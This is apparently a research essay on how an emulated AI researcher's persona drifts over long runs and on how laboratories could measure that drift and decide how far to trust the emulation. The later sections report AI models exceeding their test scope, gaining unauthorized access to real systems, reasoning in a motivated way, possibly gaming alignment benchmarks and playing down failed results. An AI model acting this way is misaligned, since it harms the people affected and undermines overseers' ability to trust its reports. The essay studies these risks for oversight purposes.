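A new conversation has no long context to weaken the persona, so disagreement there is noise. An auditor who compared two Twin-2K-500 sessions held weeks apart would find that about a fifth of the answers had changed, even without drift. The 63 people who took the same interview scored 0.94 within one conversation and lost some points for replies such as "I already answered that." Kim and colleagues did not test people again in a new conversation.

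Consistent LLM, which Abdulhai and colleagues trained specifically for consistency, scored lowest. It gave a substantive answer only 20% of the time in the interviews, so irrelevant replies may partly explain its low score.

Removing the randomness from the models' word choice did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues had seven of the systems always pick the most probable next token, but shuffled the questions. Five scores rose slightly, while OpenCharacter's fell to 0.40 and Consistent LLM's to 0.15, so the order of the questions can change an answer by itself. The questions covered only facts. The two-week retests of US adults showed that people's answers vary more on opinions than on facts such as their birth year, and an emulation's probably do too.

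Some opinions may not exist until the model states them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run had the same transcript at that point, so no run had made its own choice, and later answers were spread across the options. When the context named a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Okkonen's emulation might likewise have no view on a question that her description doesn't settle. Its first answer would then be a random draw, and once that answer was in its notes, the emulation would probably stick to it.

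Consistency can therefore come from the record rather than the persona. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, offered advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. If compaction deletes an emulation's earlier verdict, its next verdict may differ even without drift or new evidence. A laboratory measuring noise should remove the earlier answer from the context of the copies it questions.

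### How far context moves a stated belief

Changes well beyond noise are also common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models without personas before and after four kinds of activity. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs and 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's had changed. Reading long political texts changed 6.7% to 27.2% of answers to political questions, depending on the model, and web research changed 1.7% to 10.8%.

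These rates include changes caused by noise. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so noise probably explains little of the 13.5% it changed after reading. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect because the research agent collects short excerpts and summaries. An emulated researcher that reads whole papers might shift more.

Stated beliefs and actions did not always change together. After research, GPT-5 made different choices in 9.9% of the tasks meant to reveal its political stance, several times the rate at which its stated beliefs changed. This may be because the tasks are a noisier measure than direct questions.

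None of these figures shows whether a change was justified, since a good argument ought to change some minds.

### A detector that wins the emulation over

In an invented example, Okkonen's emulation gives a deception detector a 22% chance of working on new models at step 1. At step 400, it says 68% and recommends the detector. In between, the emulation tested the detector on short inputs at step 150, and the detector passed. At step 260, it read a long, favorable report by the company that sells the detector. The rest of the run was routine work.

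Both percentages are averages over 20 copies of the run at that step. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference is

$$12\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{20}} \approx 3.8$$

points, so noise can't explain a rise of 46.

The emulation wrote in its notes that it changed its mind because the detector passed a test on short inputs, which is a reason Okkonen would respect. But when the laboratory questions copies of the emulation from step 140, before that test, their answers already average 42%. The test therefore can't explain the first 20 points of the rise.

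A stated reason can be wrong even when the timing fits. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence from a finished transcript alone. People also explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response.

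Nine of the fifteen models that Wu tested almost always objected when told they had made the opposite choice. For some models, this depended on having their earlier reasoning in the context. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time when it could see its reasons and 51.7% when it could see only its choice. A summary that keeps an emulation's verdict but drops its reasons could leave the emulation similarly open to false accounts, and it might then invent new reasons. The lack of a stated reason is also weak evidence of drift, since a real researcher can gain confidence gradually without being able to name a decisive result.

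The laboratory then edits copies of the run at step 400, replacing pieces of evidence with a note that they are unavailable.

| Evidence removed | Average answer |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Short-input result | 60% |
| Company report | 57% |
| Both | 45% |

Removing both pieces of evidence lowers the answer by 23 points, more than the sum of the 8 and 11 points from removing each alone, because either piece can partly support the conclusion without the other. This redundancy can make important evidence look irrelevant when only one piece is removed. *DataTrace* (2026) hid key evidence from agents that were tracing faults in data systems, and relatively few conclusions changed. Redundant evidence is one possible explanation. The experiment also did not repeat runs with the evidence left in, so it can't show how many conclusions would have changed anyway.

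Geng and colleagues redacted the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic from conservative texts. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases whether or not those sentences were included. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. However, 200 sentences are a small part of a book, and the rest may support the same outlook.

The emulation's later notes may also still refer to the missing result. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids this problem by deleting a document from an agent's search results at the step where it appeared and rerunning every later step. To do this for the short-input test, the laboratory would have to rerun 250 steps several times with the result and several times without it, because reruns also diverge by chance.

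Copies of a run restarted from the same saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a tool-use environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a failure rate of 5% and in 20 states at 20%, because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. The test didn't involve a language model, and the final task results were unaffected.

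Even if removing evidence reversed the whole change, the laboratory would know only that the evidence had caused it. Okkonen distrusts companies' tests of their own products, so the 11 points that depend on the company report count against the emulation, even though they are a response to evidence.

**Unrelated opinions.** The laboratory also asks 30 questions that the run gave Okkonen no reason to reconsider. It chooses questions on which she disagrees with the plain model. Between steps 1 and 400, the emulation changes its answer to 12 of them, whereas noise alone would change about 3.

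Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, offer a way to score this contrast. Their benchmark tests how well models from 2024 track a user's changing beliefs, but the same measure can be applied to an emulation's own beliefs:

$$\text{ESI} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{new evidence}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{no new evidence})$$

If the emulation also changed its answers to 8 of 10 questions on which it had received evidence, its score would be 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. An emulation that changes every opinion and one that changes none both get 0, so a laboratory should report the two rates separately.

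Truly unrelated questions are also hard to find. If the detector impressed Okkonen, she might reasonably become more optimistic about similar methods. Her view of the detector would be less likely to affect her answers about how to write a paper or run a meeting.

Of the 12 changed answers, 11 moved toward the plain model's, which looks like reversion, though noise would produce some of the same pattern. The laboratory chose these questions because the simulated individual and the plain model disagreed on them, so the answers had more room to move closer than to move apart. The laboratory should repeat the questions at step 1 and check how often the answers move toward the plain model's.

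Direction says less about the detector itself. If the detector really works, good evidence should bring Okkonen and the plain model closer together.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a more general principle about predictable changes. A rational person can't expect to become more confident tomorrow, because that expectation would already be a reason to be more confident today. If *b* is the current belief and Δ*b* the next change, then

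$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

Their score is the slope *M* in the regression

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + M b + \epsilon$$

and should be zero for a rational reasoner. Across six models and three subjects, it was positive in all 18 tests of step-by-step reasoning without special instructions. The models became more convinced of whatever they already leaned toward. When they judged whether a conference should accept a paper, the average slope was 0.086. A model that started 50 points higher would therefore rise about 4 points more at each step of reasoning.

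An emulation's doubts could grow stronger in the same way without new evidence, and a test for reversion would miss it. The principle is less useful for judging Okkonen from outside. A laboratory that knows she is too pessimistic can predict that good evidence will raise her estimates, even though she may be rational.

**Fresh copies with the same evidence.** Finally, the laboratory gives ten new copies Okkonen's description, the short-input result and the company report, but none of the run's other history. They average 47%. The evidence accounts for about 25 points of the rise, and the rest of the run accounts for the other 21. Removing the evidence gave a similar split.

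This is probably the most useful of the five tests, because it needs no editing of a long record. The ten copies' agreement rules out noise, but they run on the same model and may all misread the evidence in the same way. The file may also omit small observations from routine work that gave Okkonen good reason to be more confident. The 21 points alone would not prove drift, but together with the changes in unrelated opinions, they make it the most likely explanation.

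If Okkonen then reads the file herself and moves from 20% to 35%, the laboratory can complete the calculation:

$$68 - 22 = \underbrace{(35 - 20)}_{15} + \underbrace{\big[(68 - 35) - (22 - 20)\big]}_{31}$$

Of the 31 points of drift, 21 came from the rest of the run. The other 10 came from an imperfect likeness at the start, since even a fresh emulation finds this evidence more persuasive than she does. Repeating her description every hundred steps might reduce the 21 points, but it wouldn't help with the other 10.

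### Rules for permitting change

Some systems set rules in advance for what can change a persona. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen et al., 2026) separates a character's lasting beliefs from its temporary state. Mood and priorities can change at every turn, but a lasting belief can change only after a review. Each proposed revision must cite the evidence for and against it and state the situations to which it applies. The system then runs the old and new versions side by side, in situations where the revision should matter and in others where it shouldn't. If the revision passes, the system adopts the new version and keeps the old one on file.

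Fu and colleagues tried this on the young protagonist of the television series *Young Sheldon*. They built his profile from the 22 episodes of the first season, then processed the other 119 with a review after each season. In season 3, for example, the system inferred that he would accept his family's authority for the time being instead of confronting it. Only two episodes supported this, and both had other plausible explanations, so the review limited the revision to similar family situations. In the test situations, the score for how closely his replies matched the intended change then rose from 0.43 to 0.96 out of 1.

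That shows the system can make a change, but not that it picks the right ones. All six reviews ended in a revision, so they didn't test whether the system could leave the persona alone. The same model proposed the revisions, produced the reference decisions and graded the results. The revisions also made little difference to ordinary dialogue, where the full system scored 4.48 out of 5 and the unchanged first-season profile scored 4.45.

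The revised beliefs describe when the boy should choose restraint or an indirect reply over confrontation. A child may well become less confrontational as he grows up, but so would a character reverting to the default assistant persona. A reviewer that runs on the same model is poorly placed to tell which has happened.

For an emulated researcher, such a system would at least produce a dated list of approved changes. The list would have no entry for the detector's rise from 22% to 42% before step 150, which would alert an auditor. But the rules cover only the written profile, not the emulation's memories and working notes, so the auditor would also have to test the emulation's decisions. The reviewer should be a different model or, better, Okkonen.

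### When the original can't settle the question

Even Okkonen may not know how she would have changed. Asking her whether the evidence would have persuaded her is unreliable, given how readily Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. It is better to show her the evidence and record her answer before she sees the emulation's. But she can see the evidence for the first time only once, and her single answer is noisy. She would also spend perhaps an hour reading a file that the emulation took 400 steps to assemble, and she might have reacted differently if she had done that work herself.

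If she is unavailable, the laboratory could use her past changes of mind as tests. It could build an emulation from what she wrote before a known reversal, give it the evidence that persuaded her, and see whether its view shifts as far as hers did. The model may have learned about the reversal in training, so unpublished cases from her notebooks or letters would be best, though most researchers would provide only a handful.

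The laboratory could also show the file to colleagues who share Okkonen's general outlook. If their estimates are between 30% and 55%, the fresh copies' 47% is plausible for someone like her, and 68% is suspicious. This is weak evidence about Okkonen herself, since the laboratory may have chosen to emulate her because she often disagrees with her colleagues.

Some questions may have no single answer. Whether she came to trust the detector might have depended on which result she saw first or whom she talked to that week. *O<sub>t</sub>* would then be a range of views, and the laboratory could object only to an emulation whose views fell outside that range. Opinions that the run gave her no reason to reconsider are easier to judge, because she would probably still hold them.

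## How loss of fidelity over time affects trust in an emulated researcher

People usually trust an emulated researcher because they already trust the original. That reason holds only while the emulation keeps making the decisions the original would make, so a test at the start of a run is weak evidence of whether the emulation can be trusted at step 5,000.

### Trust inherited from a person

For Okkonen, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

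1. Okkonen is trustworthy as a researcher.
2. The emulation decides as Okkonen would.
3. Therefore, the emulation is trustworthy as a researcher.

johnswentworth gives the argument in its plainest form. Simulated researchers will do no worse than the real ones would have done. He assumes that the model really is trying to imitate them, and he expects imitation to become more dangerous the further it has to go beyond existing work. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen argues that if a persona captures your values, preferences and personality, you can trust it as much as you trust yourself. His version relies on a deeper likeness, because a model that shares Okkonen's reasons should also decide as she would in situations she has never faced.

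The most rigorous version is a proof by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They describe an imitator that learns from a person while it acts, and bound the probability that it causes events the person would almost never cause. This bound approaches zero as the person's own probability of causing the event does, but far more slowly. If Okkonen would practically never delete a colleague's data, her imitator would be unlikely to do it either.

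The imitator keeps several models of the person that fit her past choices. For each action *a*, it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives:

$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far and Π<sub>*h*</sub> is the set of plausible models. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model of Okkonen gives a 90% chance that she tests short inputs and a 10% chance that she scales up, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator then tests short inputs with probability 60%, scales up with probability 10% and asks her with probability 30%. It asks less often as it learns, and in a toy simulation of 32,768 steps it asked about 487 times.

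The proof requires one of the models to be exactly right about the person, which nobody can expect for Okkonen. The imitator's errors also have to stay small for its whole lifetime, and it has to be able to consult her whenever its models disagree, which an emulation running alone can't do. Several emulations built on the same language model might also revert together, and since they would then agree with each other, nothing would prompt them to consult her.

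### Adding the step number

Premise 2 has to state that the emulation decides as Okkonen would at a specific step *t*. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of decisions at step *t* that match what she would decide. A test before the run estimates *F*(0), which may already be low because models copy a researcher's style much better than her reasoning. Trusting the work at step 5,000 requires knowing *F*(5,000).

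Fidelity can fall during a run even if the persona stays intact. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that errs with probability *ε* in the situations the original person gets into. Over *T* steps, its total error can be as large as

$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

because one mistake can lead to situations the person would never have been in, where the imitator may go wrong at every remaining step. With *ε* = 0.001, the limit is 10 errors in 100 steps. In 1,000 steps it is 1,000 errors, so the result no longer rules anything out. This is a worst case. If the imitator can recover from its mistakes and its training takes advantage of this, the limit is *Tε*, or one error in 1,000 steps. Okkonen's emulation could rerun a badly designed experiment, but a false conclusion in its notes might affect everything it does afterwards.

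### Three time courses

Fidelity could fall in at least three ways, each with some evidence from a related case. The fictional characters faded gradually, many models shifted early in coding sessions and then stayed stable, and Paul disappeared from one message to the next. The numbers below are invented to show how much the time course matters.

**Gradual decay to a floor.** Suppose fidelity starts at 0.9 and falls toward 0.6 with a time constant of 50 turns:

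$$F(t) = 0.6 + 0.3\,e^{-t/50}$$

The average over *T* turns is

$$\bar{F} = 0.6 + 0.3 \cdot \frac{50}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/50}\right)$$

which is 0.63 for 500 turns. By turn 100, fidelity is already down to 0.64, so a laboratory that first checks at turn 500 will find that nearly all the work came from something close to the floor.

Suppose fidelity drops from 0.9 to 0.7 at step 25 and stays there. The average over 5,000 steps is 0.70. A check at step 50 predicts fidelity for the rest of the run well, but a check at step 10 overestimates it because the drop hasn't happened yet.

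**A sudden switch.** Suppose each resumption has a 1% chance of losing the persona for good. The chance that it survives 100 resumptions is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and half of all such runs will have lost it by the 69th. An emulation that wakes every half hour reaches 100 resumptions in about two days. If fidelity is 0.9 with the persona and 0.6 without it, the average across many runs is 0.79. That is higher than under gradual decay, but it describes no individual run at any moment. Some runs are fine throughout, and others are at the floor from the second day.

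| Time course | Average in the first 10 turns or steps | Average over the run | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decay | 0.87 | 0.63 | Often in the first 100 turns, then occasionally |
| Early shift | 0.90 | 0.70 | Soon after real work begins, then occasionally |
| Sudden switch | 0.90 | 0.79 | After every resumption and compaction |

The three emulations look almost the same in the first ten turns or steps, so a test that early can't show which course a run will follow. Until someone measures which course emulated researchers follow, a laboratory would need all three kinds of check. It would also have to find out whether decay depends on user turns or agent steps, because the evidence for gradual decay comes from conversations and an autonomous run has few user turns.

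For each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in fidelity from 0.9 to 0.6, a laboratory needs about 29 independent decisions from early in the run and 29 from late in it. Detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 with the same probability takes 196 at each point. Okkonen would have to make the same decisions herself, so in practice a laboratory could probably detect only large losses.

### Which changes matter for safety

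An average fidelity score gives every decision equal weight. Of 500 decisions in a run, perhaps five concern whether to report a result that embarrasses the project. An emulation that gets all five wrong scores only one percentage point lower.

Values matter most for trust. If Okkonen would stop a project that endangered people and her emulation would continue it, their agreement about benchmarks gives the laboratory little reason to trust the emulation. Caution also matters, including whether the emulation asks before deleting data or giving an agent internet access. So does willingness to report bad results, because the laboratory relies on those reports to catch other problems. The laboratory could test this willingness by giving copies of the emulation a failed experiment late in the run and reading how they describe it.

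A change of tone is harmless in itself, such as when Okkonen's emulation starts to use bullet points or calls itself an AI. But some apparent changes of tone are changes in caution. If the emulation drops her "probably", a colleague may act on a finding that she would have checked again. If the emulation sounds less like her, the scaffold may also have lost her description, which would be a good reason to check the emulation's decisions.

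### Short runs with fresh starts

One way to limit drift is to keep every run short. Under the gradual decay above, restarting every 25 turns would raise the average fidelity from 0.63 to 0.84. A comment on johnswentworth's post suggests a version in which the simulated researcher repeatedly wakes up on the same date, with a written record of all previous work but no memory of it. This was mainly meant to keep the model from predicting a future in which AI has taken over, but it would also limit drift.

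Fresh starts help less with the other two time courses. If the shift comes with the first real tool output, as it did in some models, every short run will repeat it. If the scaffold sometimes omits the persona description, each start is another chance to omit it, although the damage ends with that run as long as the next start includes it.

The written record is the greater weakness. A research project may need thousands of steps, so fresh copies have to read what earlier copies wrote. The memory swaps showed that such notes can strongly change an agent, so a chain of short runs could drift like one long run. Okkonen could prevent much of this by correcting the notes at each handover. With restarts every 25 turns, she would have to correct them about 20 times in 500 turns.

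### Checks during the run

The laboratory could instead let the run continue and inspect it along the way. johnswentworth recommends something similar for simulated research, starting with the near future and reading the output before going further. Branwen would leave much of the checking to the emulation. He expects its questions to its principal to fall to a few hard ones a day, but he regards an agent that never asks as untrustworthy. An agent that acted alone on 99% of 5,000 steps would still ask 50 questions.

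However, an emulation that has drifted may not be unsure. The default assistant could choose a larger benchmark run with complete confidence, without considering whether Okkonen would object, so the laboratory should schedule some of the checks itself.

It also has to discard work when a check fails. If it checks after every 20 resumptions, and each resumption has a 1% chance of losing the persona, about 18% of the intervals will contain a loss. On average, the wrong character will have produced roughly half of the work in those intervals. Checking the system prompt at every resumption would take little effort and catch this fault at once, but it wouldn't detect gradual decay.

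Interventions can cause problems of their own if the emulation has never had to deal with them. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) compares two ways of adding a safety layer, which restricts an imitator to safe actions. If the imitator trains with the layer in place, its shortfall relative to the original grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. If the layer is added after training, the shortfall can grow with the square of the length, because the imitator hasn't learned to recover from the situations the layer puts it in. The quadratic growth occurs in an environment built to show the problem, and nobody has tested whether it carries over to language models. Still, a laboratory that plans to block or redirect Okkonen's emulation should include those interruptions in its tests.

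### Falling back on the default assistant

Another reply is that reversion is harmless because the default assistant is safe. At worst, Okkonen's emulation becomes a helpful and honest AI that its developer trained to avoid harm. Models playing the fictional characters did refuse harmful requests more often as they drifted out of character, so reversion can make a model safer.

But this reply depends on a different argument:

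1. The developer's training made the default assistant trustworthy as a researcher.
2. An emulation that loses Okkonen decides as the default assistant would.
3. Therefore, the emulation is still trustworthy as a researcher.

The laboratory is now relying on the model's training rather than on Okkonen's trustworthiness. If the training were enough, the laboratory would have needed her only for her skill. The second premise is also doubtful, because a model that loses its persona can instead adopt a stock character, a partner's role or whatever the remaining prompt describes.

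Evidence on the training is mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In a review published by the evaluation group METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so better evidence may exist.

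METR's low risk rating is weak support for the claim that reversion is harmless. A laboratory would let an emulation run unsupervised for thousands of steps only if the underlying model was very capable, and greater capability undermines METR's main reason for considering the risk low. The rating also concerns catastrophic harm, and a model that poses little risk of catastrophe could still play down a failed experiment.

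Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment issues behind recent incidents: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both would be serious faults in a researcher. One incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so these runs don't show how often it would misbehave in ordinary research.

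Some evidence is more reassuring. After four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). However, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan flagged, so it could have missed problems that its training had taught it to overlook. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related doubt about alignment benchmarks, since it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game them.

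Safety tests may also miss misalignment in an emulation that has drifted. Anthropic acknowledges that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects. Losing a persona after several thousand steps of research is an unusual context, so good behavior in short tests of the default assistant is limited evidence of how the emulation will behave.

Even a perfectly safe assistant might be a poor substitute for Okkonen's judgment. A laboratory would want Okkonen to decide which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize, and Mythos 5 made poor choices about both when METR (2026) gave it an open-ended research task in June.

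Reversion to the underlying model's default persona would be most dangerous if the emulated researcher's job was to evaluate AI systems. The emulation shares the model's weights, so it was never a fully independent judge. But after reversion, the model would be assessing methods for detecting deception in models like itself, with little left of the researcher's skeptical judgment, which was supposed to catch what the developer's training had missed.
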